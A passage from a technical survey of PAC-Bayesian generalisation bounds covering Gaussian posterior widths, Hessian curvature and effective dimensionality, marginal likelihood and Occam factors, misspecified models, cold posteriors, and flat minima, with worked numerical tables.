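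Hinton and van Camp also note that this saving has a drawback, because noisier weights make the network's outputs vary more, so the errors take longer to transmit. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, R̂(Q) corresponds to the length of the message that transmits the errors. The KL enters the bound through the Donsker–Varadhan formula, so nobody has to send a message, but the coding argument explains why a quantity that measures movement from P should fall when Q becomes vaguer.

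### Gaussian priors and posteriors

Let P be N(w₀, s²I) and Q be N(w, σ²I) in d dimensions. The average of ln(1/P) under Q is (d/2) ln(2πs²) + (dσ² + ‖w − w₀‖²)/(2s²), and the entropy of Q is (d/2) ln(2πeσ²). Subtracting gives

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ d( σ²/s² − 1 − ln(σ²/s²) ) + ‖w − w₀‖²/s² ].

The part in round brackets is the contribution of width to the complexity term and depends only on σ/s, while the last part is the contribution of distance.

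The table gives the two parts of the KL, in nats, and the complexity term of McAllester's bound for an example with d = 1,000 parameters, s = 1, ‖w − w₀‖² = 10, n = 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

| Width σ | Average ln(1/P) | Entropy of Q | KL | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 924 | −3,186 | 4,110 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 929 | −884 | 1,813 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1,049 | 726 | 323 | 0.13 |
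| 1 | 1,424 | 1,419 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2,924 | 2,112 | 812 | 0.20 |

Widening Q from σ = 0.1 to σ = 1 increases the average description length of a draw by 495 nats, because draws land further from the centre of the prior. The entropy of Q rises by 2,303 nats, so the KL falls by 1,808. When σ is far below s, halving σ adds almost exactly one bit per parameter to the KL, as if each weight had to be specified to one more binary digit.

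The KL is smallest at σ = s and rises again beyond it. A posterior wider than the prior often draws weights that are improbable under P, and their description length grows with σ², while the posterior's entropy grows only with ln σ.

Widening Q does not change the distance term of the KL, which is 5 nats at every width in the table. If training had instead moved each weight by one prior standard deviation, the distance term would be 500 nats, and no choice of σ could bring the complexity term below 0.16. When σ = s, the KL consists only of the distance term. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, points out that for a prior centred at zero this is the familiar squared-weight penalty, ‖w‖²/(2σ²).

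The table also leaves out R̂(Q). Going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1 lowers the complexity term by 0.10, so it tightens the bound only if the average training error rises by less than ten percentage points. Most networks would be unlikely to meet this condition. In 1,000 dimensions, noise with σ = 1 has a typical length of about 32, ten times the distance that training moved the weights. If the predictions depended on all the weights about equally, a draw from Q would probably predict little better than a draw from P.

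The width that counts is relative to the prior, so a better choice of s can rescue a fairly narrow posterior. For given σ and w, the KL is smallest at s² = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖²/d, where it equals

(d/2) ln( 1 + ‖w − w₀‖²/(dσ²) ).

At σ = 0.1 the best s is 0.14, and the KL drops from 1,813 nats to 347. A wider posterior still has a smaller KL, since the same formula gives 20 nats at σ = 0.5. Hinton and van Camp also fitted the prior's mean and variance during training, but ignored the description length of these two numbers. A PAC-Bayesian bound must include a term for choosing the prior this way. If the user fixes a grid of 100 values of s beforehand and divides δ equally among them, this term is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

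### How wide each direction should be

Using a single σ for all directions gives a looser bound than necessary when the network tolerates noise much better in some directions than in others. Suppose w is a minimum of the training loss and the loss is roughly quadratic around it. Choose axes along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and let hᵢ be the curvature along axis i. Moving by xᵢ along each axis raises the loss by ½Σhᵢxᵢ², so Gaussian noise with standard deviations σᵢ along these axes raises it by ½Σhᵢσᵢ² on average. The prior N(w₀, s²I) has the same variance in every direction, so the KL also splits into a sum over these axes.

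The bound for a fixed λ contains R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ, and its other terms do not depend on Q. Along axis i, the part that depends on the width is

½hᵢσᵢ² + (1/(2λ)) [ σᵢ²/s² − 1 − ln(σᵢ²/s²) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to σᵢ² to zero gives

1/σᵢ² = 1/s² + λhᵢ.

In a flat direction the best width is close to s, and in a sharp direction it is close to 1/√(λhᵢ). It never exceeds s. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, derived this covariance up to a difference in notation, and Balsubramani obtains it as well. Substituting it back into the KL gives the width cost of axis i:

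½ [ ln(1 + λhᵢs²) + 1/(1 + λhᵢs²) − 1 ].

With s = 1 and λ = 5,000, which is about the best λ for a KL of 323 nats and 10,000 examples, the formulas give the following values.

| Curvature h | Best width σ | Width cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.000006 |

Flat directions add very little to the complexity term. Their contribution shrinks with the square of the curvature, so a million directions like the one in the last row would add only about 6 nats in total. In sharp directions, the contribution grows logarithmically with curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature adds about 2.3 nats per direction.

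Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 directions in the earlier example have curvature 1 and the other 980 have curvature 0.000001. If all directions must share one σ, the 20 sharp directions keep it small. The best shared value is about 0.06, at which noise raises the training loss by 0.04 and the complexity term is 0.34. If each direction can have its own σ, the KL is about 80 nats including the distance cost, noise raises the loss by 0.0025, and the complexity term is 0.07. The two cases differ only in the shape of Q. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) used separate widths for trained networks by aligning a Gaussian posterior with the Hessian's eigenvectors.

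Adding the KL to λ times the rise in loss gives a total of ½ ln(1 + λhᵢs²) for each axis. Balsubramani concludes that flatness should be measured by the sum of these terms over the whole spectrum, not by the largest eigenvalue alone. One very sharp direction among a million flat ones adds a few nats to the sum, while moderate curvature in every direction can add hundreds of thousands.

The calculation depends on the quadratic approximation, which is least reliable in the flat directions because the perturbations are largest there. It also assumes that w is a true minimum. Achille and colleagues note that the approximation breaks down if some curvature is negative, because the loss then appears to fall without limit as the noise grows. Negative curvature is common in practice. Balsubramani found negative Hessian eigenvalues in every trained network examined in one set of experiments with a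 Wide-ResNet, an image classifier. Achille and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each change in the weights and has no negative eigenvalues. The bound remains valid even when the approximation is poor, because it holds for any Q. A poor approximation only leads to a poor choice of Q, and sampling from that Q shows the actual R̂(Q).

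Leaving 1/s² out of the formula for the width is worse. Balsubramani computes a generalisation bound for a posterior whose variances are proportional to 1/hᵢ. The posterior is then wider than the prior in flat directions, and the KL rises again, as it did at σ = 2 in the first table. For a network with 1.47 million parameters and 50,000 training images, this bound is non-vacuous only if the arithmetic mean of the inverse curvatures is less than 1.15 times their geometric mean. That requires almost equal curvature in every direction, whereas flat directions are useful when curvatures differ widely. With the prior's precision restored, the posterior's width in directions of zero curvature adds nothing to the KL, though the bound could still be vacuous if too many of the other directions are sharp.

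### The effective number of parameters

The same algebra yields a count of the directions that matter. Along each axis, the rise in loss ½hᵢσᵢ² equals 1/(2λ) times hᵢ/(hᵢ + α), where α = 1/(λs²). This fraction is close to 1 for a sharp direction and close to 0 for a flat one. Its sum,

N_eff = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α),

is the *effective dimensionality* of the Hessian, which *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) credits to MacKay's work of 1992 and interprets as the number of parameters that the data have determined. In the example with 20 sharp directions, N_eff is about 25 out of 1,000. With the best widths, noise raises the training loss by exactly N_eff/(2λ) in the quadratic approximation.

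N_eff does not determine the bound by itself. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), which associates a lower effective dimensionality with flatter solutions, also says that it is not a generalisation bound but can enter one. The formula for the width cost shows how, because summing it over all axes gives

½ [ Σ ln(1 + λhᵢs²) − N_eff ].

If the 20 sharp directions became a hundred times sharper, N_eff would hardly change, but the KL would rise by 46 nats. N_eff also depends on s and λ. As the prior widens, α falls towards zero and every direction with any curvature eventually counts in full. Achille and colleagues point out that the bound becomes vacuous in this limit, so a completely flat prior gives no guarantee.

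Whether real networks have few sharp directions is an empirical question. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* reports that, typically, a small number of eigenvalues grow large during training while the rest stay near zero. *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes a PAC-Bayesian posterior that spreads out along the directions with small eigenvalues, because the training data strongly constrain only a limited number of combinations of weights. The paper's bound is smaller when the remaining eigenvalues decay faster.

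For models that are linear in their parameters, algebra alone limits the number of curved directions. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) considers a posterior with precision αI + βJᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's training-set outputs with respect to its parameters. A direction that changes none of those outputs has zero curvature, so the posterior's width along it adds nothing to the complexity term. The number of remaining directions is at most n times the number of outputs per example, however many parameters the model has, so adding parameters need not loosen the bound.

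This limit still allows a classifier with ten outputs and 50,000 training examples to have 500,000 curved directions. McAllester's bound becomes vacuous at a KL of 2n, or 100,000 nats. To keep the bound non-vacuous, the KL must average less than 0.2 nats per curved direction, so many of those directions have to be fairly flat too.

### Can a concentrated posterior tighten the bound?

Under a fixed continuous prior, the KL grows without limit as Q shrinks to a point. In the Gaussian formula, the term −d ln(σ/s) goes to infinity as σ goes to zero. This happens because the prior probability of a small ball around w shrinks like the d-th power of its radius, so specifying the ball takes more and more bits. Seldin calls this an "explosion" of the KL and infers that PAC-Bayesian classifiers over continuous parameters are inherently randomised. The KL also grows without limit if Q collapses in only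 one direction. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* proposes estimating a network's uncertainty with a Gaussian that has unit variance in the directions that leave the predictions unchanged and zero variance in all others. That distribution has infinite KL from any prior with a density on the full parameter space, so it could not serve as Q in these bounds without some width in those other directions.

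Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a more concentrated posterior can have a smaller complexity term. They write each u × v weight matrix W as a product ABᵀ, where A is u × r, B is v × r and the rank r is small, and they learn an independent Gaussian for every entry of A and B. Every matrix drawn this way has rank at most r. Such matrices occupy zero volume in the space of all u × v matrices, so the posterior over W is extremely concentrated and has no density. They prove that its complexity term is about √(r(u + v)/(uv)) times as large as the term for independent Gaussians on every entry of W. This factor is 0.35 for a 256 × 256 matrix at rank 16, which occurs in one of their transformers.

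The two results are compatible because Toure and Stephens change the prior as well. They place P on A and B and compute the KL there, where both distributions have densities. This implies a prior over W that, like the posterior, is confined to low-rank matrices. With an ordinary Gaussian prior over all of W, the KL would have been infinite. The reduction in KL comes from committing to low rank before seeing the data. Within the space of A and B, widening the posterior still lowers the KL until the posterior is about as wide as the prior.

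The size of the saving also depends on the assumption that the largest KL of any one parameter is the same in both models. The proof bounds each model's KL by its number of parameters times this largest value, so the factor is a ratio of two upper limits, and the true KLs could compare differently. At rank 16, the 256 × 256 matrix has 8,192 parameters instead of 65,536, so the advantage disappears if the KL per parameter is more than eight times as large. With unit priors and posterior means at the prior's centre, that would happen if the posterior could have a width of 0.5 for the full matrix but only 0.04 for the factors. Toure and Stephens state the general condition and expect it to hold when both models use similar variances. Counting parameters also ignores flat directions. If a full-rank posterior matches the prior along most axes, those axes add almost nothing to its KL, however many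 there are.

Their own calculation supports a narrower claim, that low rank helped the bound most at ranks lower than those they chose for prediction. For a trained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the PAC-Bayesian bound was vacuous at full rank and became non-vacuous only below a rank of about 11. The LSTM in their air-quality forecasting experiment used ranks of 14 and 20.

A posterior concentrated on a single point can still have a finite KL if the prior is discrete, as in the Occam bound. Bounds for compressed networks do this by rounding the weights to a limited set of values. The posterior's entropy is then zero, so nothing is subtracted from the description length of the weights, and that full length must be short for the bound to be tight.

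## Bayesian analysis: Occam's razor and the spread of predictive distributions

*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) showed that Bayes' rule penalises needlessly complex models without an added penalty term. The penalty depends on the fraction of the prior that remains plausible given the data. For one common loss function, this Bayesian calculation is the same problem as minimising a PAC-Bayesian bound.

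### The Occam factor

A Bayesian model consists of a prior P over parameters w and a probability p(D|w) for every possible data set D. The *marginal likelihood*, or evidence, is the average of that probability over the prior, Z(D) = E_P p(D|w). As a function of D, it is the model's prior predictive distribution, so it sums to one over all possible data sets. A flexible model can fit many data sets, but it spreads its probability over them, which leaves less for each. If a simpler model also fits the observed data, it usually has the higher marginal likelihood.

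*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of points on a straight line. One is a line through the origin with an unknown slope, and the other is a polynomial with 100 terms. All coefficients have standard Gaussian priors. Both models can fit the points, but a random draw from the polynomial's prior is very unlikely to look like a straight line.

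MacKay estimates Z for a posterior with a single peak. Take one parameter with a uniform prior over an interval of width Δ₀, and suppose that the posterior has width Δ around the best value ŵ. The likelihood is then close to its maximum on a share Δ/Δ₀ of the prior and small elsewhere, so

Z ≈ p(D|ŵ) × Δ/Δ₀.

The ratio Δ/Δ₀ is the *Occam factor*. With several parameters it becomes a ratio of volumes, and MacKay interprets its logarithm as the amount of information the data provide about the model. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) gives an exact definition that does not assume a sharp peak, W = Z/p(D|ŵ), which never exceeds 1.

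The Occam factor measures how much the data narrow the parameters from their prior range, not how many parameters there are. A parameter the data don't constrain contributes a factor of 1, while one confined to a tenth of its prior range contributes 1/10. A large model can therefore have a high marginal likelihood. Andrew Gelman, replying to MacKay in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), wrote that he almost always wished for a bigger model than the one he was fitting, and that bigger models need bigger prior distributions. This is consistent with the Occam factor, provided that the bigger model's prior still favours parameters that fit.

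The marginal likelihood is misleading if someone writes the model after seeing the data. MacKay cites E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which holds that the data set will be exactly the one that occurred, and so has a marginal likelihood of 1. MacKay answers that this hypothesis belongs to an immense class of similar ones, which must share the prior probability. For n binary labels there are 2ⁿ such hypotheses, so each gets a prior of 2^(−n), and the Sure Thing does no better than a model that guesses every label at random.

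### The marginal likelihood as a PAC-Bayesian objective

The *log loss* of a probabilistic predictor is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. With this loss and independent examples, nR̂(w) = −ln p(D|w), where D now stands for the labels given the inputs. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, used this fact to connect the two theories. The connection follows in one line from the Donsker–Varadhan formula with φ = −nR̂:

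nR̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) ≥ −ln E_P exp(−nR̂) = −ln Z.

Equality holds when Q is proportional to P·exp(−nR̂). This distribution is called the *Gibbs posterior*, and it is defined for other losses as well as log loss. For log loss, exp(−nR̂) is the likelihood, so the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. The Bayesian posterior therefore minimizes the left-hand side over Q, and the minimum is minus the log marginal likelihood.

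Combining this with the exact definition of the Occam factor gives

ln(1/W) = n[ R̂(Q) − R̂(ŵ) ] + KL(Q‖P)

for the Bayesian posterior Q. The Occam factor thus covers both costs of choosing a width, the KL and the extra training loss from spreading Q around the best fit. For a quadratic loss with its minimum at the prior's centre, this is the sum of ½ ln(1 + nhᵢs²) over the Hessian's axes, the total found earlier for the best Gaussian widths at λ = n.

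If the log loss always lies between 0 and b, Catoni's form of the bound turns into a statement about Z alone. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Bayesian posterior satisfies

R(Q) ≤ b/(1 − e^(−b)) · [ 1 − (Zδ)^(1/n) ].

A higher marginal likelihood Z gives a smaller upper bound on the risk. If Z^(1/n) is 0.9 and we ignore δ, the bound is 0.50 nats when the largest possible loss b is 5 and 1.00 nats when b is 10, so b affects the bound about as much as the fit does.

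Germain and colleagues extend the link to a choice among L models. Dividing δ equally among the models adds ln L to −ln Z, and the model with the highest marginal likelihood has the lowest bound. Averaging over the models replaces the largest Z with the sum of all L values, which can only tighten the bound.

### Conditions for an unbounded loss

Log loss has no upper limit, because a predictor that gives the correct label a probability of zero has infinite loss. The simplest remedy is to give zero prior probability to every parameter setting whose loss can leave a fixed interval. Germain and colleagues also prove bounds for losses with light tails. One covers *sub-Gaussian* losses, which satisfy the earlier limit exp(λ²s²/2) on exponential moments, here averaged over the prior. With λ = n, it becomes

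R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n + s²/2.

For a *sub-gamma* loss, which allows somewhat heavier tails, the last term becomes s²/(2(1 − c)), where the scale c must be below 1.

These conditions are restrictive even in linear regression with squared loss, which is the log loss for Gaussian noise up to a scale and a constant. If each input has variance v and each weight has prior variance s_P², then c must be at least 2v·s_P², so the prior cannot be wide. The required s² also grows with the number of weights and depends on the unknown true weights. With v = 1, a prior variance of 0.01, noise variance 0.1, 20 weights and a true weight vector of squared length 1, the last term is about 1.3, although the best predictor has a squared error of 0.1. With 1,000 weights, the last term is about 11.

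The last term also stays the same as n grows, because matching Bayes' rule requires λ = n. Germain and colleagues point out that a bound with λ = √n does converge to the training loss. But its best posterior is proportional to P·exp(−√n·R̂), which is much wider than the Bayesian one. The identity between the two objectives is exact, but a Bayesian who wants a useful guarantee for unbounded loss may have to give up either the usual posterior or the usual model.

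### Concentrated predictions from a wide posterior

Occam's razor favours a model whose prior predictive distribution is concentrated on few data sets, while the KL term favours a posterior over parameters that is not concentrated. These preferences are not opposites, because they concern distributions over different things.

When a classifier has no label noise, each setting of its parameters gives every data set a probability of either 0 or 1, so the marginal likelihood Z is the prior probability of the settings that fit all the labels. The Bayesian posterior is the prior restricted to those settings, and its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/Z).

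Suppose that network A fits the training labels on a share 2^(−20) of its prior, and network B on a share 2^(−200). The KL is 14 nats for A and 139 nats for B, so A has the wider posterior relative to its prior. This share of the prior is also the prior predictive probability of the labels, so the labels were more probable in advance under A than under B. Since probabilities sum to one, at most 2^20 labellings, about a million, can have a probability as high as 2^(−20) under A, out of the 2^1000 possible labellings of 1,000 training examples.

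MacKay likewise says that the Occam factor favours models for which "the required precision of the parameters" is coarse. If a model must be finely tuned to fit the data, slightly different parameters would have produced other data sets, and its prior predictive distribution also gives those data sets probability.

The volume ratio depends on the prior as much as on the posterior. If the data confine 1,000 parameters to the range of a uniform prior, doubling the prior's width for every parameter adds 1,000 ln 2, or about 693 nats, to both −ln Z and the KL divergence without changing the posterior or its predictions.

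### Spreading a language model's predictions

A less concentrated predictive distribution over labels can also tighten a bound directly, without changing KL(Q‖P). A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of V tokens, and its log loss is unbounded if it can give some token a probability near zero. *Prediction smoothing* replaces the model's probability p by

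(1 − α)p + α/V,

which mixes in the uniform distribution with weight α. Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). For V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the cap is 13.1 nats. The loss on any token rises by at most −ln(1 − α), or 0.105 nats, and it falls on tokens to which the model gave a probability below 1/V.

The cap determines the range Δ of the loss, and Hoeffding's lemma multiplies the complexity term by Δ. If KL/n is 0.01 and the logarithmic term is negligible, the complexity term is 0.07 for a loss between 0 and 1, and 0.92 nats for the smoothed log loss. Without a cap, Hoeffding's lemma gives no bound.

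Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) calculate the best α in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. One term in their bound is the cap multiplied by C, the model's description length per training token plus a small logarithmic term. The best α minimises −ln(1 − α) + C ln(V/α), and setting the derivative to zero gives α = C/(1 + C). In a typical case they describe, C is about 1/9, so the best α is about 0.1.

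| Weight α | Loss cap in nats | Largest cost of smoothing | Cost plus cap × 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.7 | 0.001 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 0.010 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.105 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.693 | 1.97 |

Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the cap by 1.6 nats, which reduces the bound by only 0.18 nats, while the largest penalty from smoothing rises by 0.59 nats. A shorter description lowers C, which lowers the best α, so a more compressible model needs less smoothing.

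### Does the marginal likelihood predict test performance?

Lotfi and colleagues object to using the marginal likelihood to choose among trained models. It measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas a user wants to know how well the posterior predicts new data. The difference shows up when Z is written as a product of sequential predictions,

Z = p(D₁) · p(D₂|D₁) · p(D₃|D₁, D₂) · …

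The early factors come from a model that has seen almost no data, and they count as much as the later ones.

For example, suppose that model A has a diffuse prior and loses 3 nats on each of its first 100 predictions, then 0.1 nats on each later one. Model B loses 0.3 nats every time. After 1,000 examples, −ln Z is 390 for A and 300 for B, so the log marginal likelihood is 90 nats higher for B, even though A will predict the next example better. The ranking changes only after 1,450 examples. The PAC-Bayesian objective gives the same ranking, since its minimum is −ln Z. This is consistent with the theorems, because A's bound is only an upper limit on its risk.

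Lotfi and colleagues show that this problem also arises in practice. The marginal likelihood can correlate negatively with the test performance of trained network architectures, and using it to tune hyperparameters can lead to both underfitting and overfitting. They also argue that the Laplace approximation, which estimates the marginal likelihood using a Gaussian around the trained weights, is a poor tool for architecture search in modern deep learning.

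Their partial remedy is the *conditional marginal likelihood*, the probability of the remaining data given the first m examples. It leaves out the early factors, and in the example above, with m = 100, it favours A by 180 nats. The identity of Germain and colleagues shows that this amounts to using the posterior after m examples as the prior for the rest, so it is the Bayesian counterpart of a data-dependent prior. Lotfi and colleagues found that it correlated with test performance across a range of data set sizes, unlike the full marginal likelihood.

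MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) was more favourable, reporting a good correlation between the evidence (marginal likelihood) and generalisation, but only for models "well matched to a problem". Lotfi and colleagues still recommend the marginal likelihood for comparing fixed hypotheses. General relativity, for instance, has a high marginal likelihood compared with rivals that could have explained many orbits of Mercury, because it could have explained few besides the observed one. The two positions are compatible because a high marginal likelihood supports a low bound, while a low marginal likelihood is only weak evidence against a trained network, especially one with a default prior not designed for the problem.

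### Misspecified models

A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of the data. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, argues that the Bayesian posterior is then too concentrated for making predictions by averaging. R(Q) is the average log loss of single draws from Q. A Bayesian prediction averages the draws' probabilities first, and its expected loss is

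B(Q) = E[ −ln E_Q p(y|x, w) ].

Jensen's inequality gives B(Q) ≤ R(Q), so a PAC-Bayesian bound on R(Q) also bounds the risk of the averaged prediction. But R(Q) is linear in Q, so a point mass on the best single parameter setting minimises it. As data accumulate, the Bayesian posterior converges on that setting, even if an average of several settings would predict better.

For example, suppose a model has only two settings, one that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on every example and one that gives it 0.1, but the labels are fair coin flips. Each setting has an expected loss of 1.20 nats, while an equal mixture predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. If 505 of 1,000 training labels are "yes", equal prior weights become posterior odds of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favor of the first setting. The Bayesian prediction is then almost exactly 0.9, and its expected loss on new data is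 1.20.

Masegosa's alternative uses a second-order version of Jensen's inequality, B(Q) ≤ R(Q) − V(Q), where V(Q) measures how much the probability given to the correct label varies among draws from Q. For the equal mixture, V(Q) is about 0.10, so the bound is 1.10 nats. This is far above the true value of B(Q), 0.69, but low enough to make the mixture preferable to either single setting. Subtracting the variance from the training objective therefore favors posteriors whose models disagree. This benefit of a wide posterior is separate from the lower KL, and it disappears if all the draws give the same predictions.

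McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, score the averaged prediction itself. With log loss, their posterior minimises the training version of B(Q) plus KL(Q‖P)/n. In the coin example, it gives the "yes" setting a weight of about 0.506, so the averaged prediction matches the observed frequency of 0.505. They prove that such posteriors concentrate when the model is correct and converge to the best mixture when it is not. The posterior is harder to compute, because it generally has no explicit density and no simple update rule for new examples.

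The mathematical point is now largely settled, because the standard posterior targets the best single parameter setting and a misspecified model may need a mixture. The main open question is whether the gain justifies the extra computation for large networks.

### Cold posteriors

In experiments, however, Bayesian neural networks have often predicted better with posteriors sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes. A temperature T makes the posterior proportional to P(w)·p(D|w)^(1/T), or to [P(w)·p(D|w)]^(1/T) if the prior is tempered as well. The first version is the Gibbs posterior with λ = n/T. A *cold posterior* has T below 1, and the *cold posterior effect* is the finding that cooling improves predictions, which Wenzel and colleagues made prominent in 2020.

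If the prior and likelihood are correct and the computation is exact, T = 1 should be best, so researchers have looked for the cause of the effect in each of these. One proposed cause is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images and so makes it unclear what counts as an independent example. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect in their 2021 experiments to augmentation, but Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect persisted under a likelihood designed to handle augmentation properly.

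Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argues that misspecification produces the cold posterior effect only when the Bayesian posterior underfits. Lowering T always reduces the average training loss of draws from the posterior. If it also reduces the test loss, another posterior has lower training and test loss than the Bayesian one, which is how Zhang defines underfitting. The result follows almost directly from this definition, but it explains how misspecification can make a sharper posterior better in one problem and a wider one better in another. Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so tuning T amounts to searching for a less misspecified model.

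Approximating the posterior can cause the effect even when the model is correct. Many methods use *mean-field* posteriors, which give each weight an independent Gaussian. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression such a posterior is too narrow in parameter space but overestimates the predictive variance, on average, for inputs like the training data.

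In the simplest case, two inputs are always equal, either both +1 or both −1 in each of 100 examples, with noise variance 1 and a standard Gaussian prior. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so the exact posterior is a long, thin ellipse. The best approximation by independent Gaussians cannot align with it.

| | Exact posterior | Mean-field posterior |
|---|---|---|
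| Variance of each weight | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| Predictive variance at input (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Predictive variance at input (1, −1) | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| KL from the prior, width part only | 2.2 nats | 3.6 nats |

Cooling the mean-field posterior to T = 0.5 gives it the exact predictive variance at (1, 1), where the training data lie. At (1, −1), its variance is a hundred times too small even before cooling, which shrinks it further. The mean-field posterior also has the higher KL, so the wider, exact posterior has both a lower complexity term and steadier predictions on familiar inputs. If cooling a mean-field posterior improves predictions, wide posteriors are not necessarily harmful, because the problem may be the posterior's shape.

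Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) made the most recent broad comparison in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers on three standard data sets without augmentation, using seven approximate methods, four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10^(−7). The cold posterior effect depended little on the prior family and much more on the method. It was pronounced for mean-field methods, mixed for the Laplace approximation, and weak for methods that represent the posterior by a set of separately trained networks kept apart by a repulsive force. Those sets of networks also predicted best, often matching or beating ordinary training. The priors were all simple, with fixed settings, so better-designed priors may still matter. Zhang notes that several earlier studies removed the effect by changing the prior or likelihood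 while keeping the same approximate method, which is a reason not to blame approximation alone.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that if a model's posterior concentrates as data accumulate, all temperatures in a fixed range eventually give nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is misspecified. Adjusting the temperature can still help in small samples, and their assumptions do not hold for Bayesian neural networks. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes practical recommendations for choosing the temperature as an open question, and shows that cross-validation can drive the power on the likelihood towards zero or, with some probability, to infinity.

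The PAC-Bayesian theorems hold for every Q, including cold posteriors, but cooling can greatly increase the complexity term. If the prior is Gaussian and is tempered along with the likelihood, a temperature of 10^(−7) narrows the posterior even over weights that the data leave unconstrained, and each of these weights adds about 7.6 nats to the KL. McAllester's bound would then be vacuous for any network with more than about one such weight for every four training examples, even if its averaged predictions did well on the test set.

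## Theorems that put robustness to perturbation into the bound

In McAllester's bound, a network's tolerance to noise appears only through R̂(Q), so its effect is hard to see. Several theorems include a separate term for this tolerance, such as the curvature of the loss or the size of the loss gradient. Some also extend the guarantee from the Gibbs predictor to the single network at the centre of Q.

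### Flat minima and expected sharpness

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a training algorithm that searches for low-error regions instead of low-error points. Their longer account, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings where the error hardly changes. Because any point in such a region will do, a few bits are enough to specify the weights, and they argued that this short description length implies little overfitting.

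The PAC-Bayesian version replaces the region with a noise distribution. Let Q be N(w, σ²I) and write a draw from it as w + u. Then

R̂(Q) = R̂(w) + E_u[ R̂(w + u) − R̂(w) ].

The last part is the *expected sharpness*. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) recommends considering it together with the KL instead of by itself. At a minimum of the training loss, the expected sharpness is about (σ²/2)·T, where T is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all the curvatures.

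With a Gaussian prior of width s, we can work out how T affects the bound when all d weights share one width. For a fixed λ, the best width satisfies 1/σ² = 1/s² + λT/d. At that width, the expected sharpness and the width part of the KL together add

(d/(2λ)) · ln(1 + λs²T/d)

to the bound. This grows with T but never exceeds s²T/2. Take a million weights, s = 0.01 and λ = 50,000. A trace of 1,000 adds 0.05 to the bound, and a trace of 10,000 adds 0.49. The distance that training moved the weights costs extra, at 0.1 for a total distance of 1 and 0.4 for a distance of 2, so a flat minimum far from the prior's centre still has a loose bound.

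*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses the same two quantities, sharpness and parameter norm, without examining the trained weights. It constructs by hand a transformer that solves the task and calculates that network's norm and sharpness. The resulting bound also applies to any trained network that fits the training data with no larger norm or sharpness, but it doesn't establish whether training finds such a network.

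A network's weights can be noisy in use, for example when hardware stores them imprecisely. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the risk of a network under weight noise of a given size. Evaluating the training loss under larger noise raises that loss but lowers a term of the bound that depends on ‖w‖²/σ². The tightest bound can therefore come from training with more noise than the network will have in use.

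### Gaussian noise falls on a thin shell

In many dimensions, Gaussian noise u almost never lands near its centre. Its squared length is a sum of d independent terms, with mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d). The length itself is close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ however large d is. With σ = 0.01 and a million weights, the typical distance from w is 10, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The probability that a draw lands within 9 of w is below e^(−9000).

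A very low loss at and near w therefore does not tighten the bound unless the loss is also low at a distance of about 10 from w. The Hessian at w describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood, so (σ²/2)·T is an extrapolation at that distance.

The loss needs to be low only on average over the shell, not in every direction. If one direction has curvature 1 and the others are flat, a move of length 10 along the sharp direction would raise a quadratic loss by 50. But a typical draw moves only about 0.01 along that direction, which raises the loss by 0.00005, a million times less. When a single direction has all the curvature, the worst-case rise is always d times the average rise.

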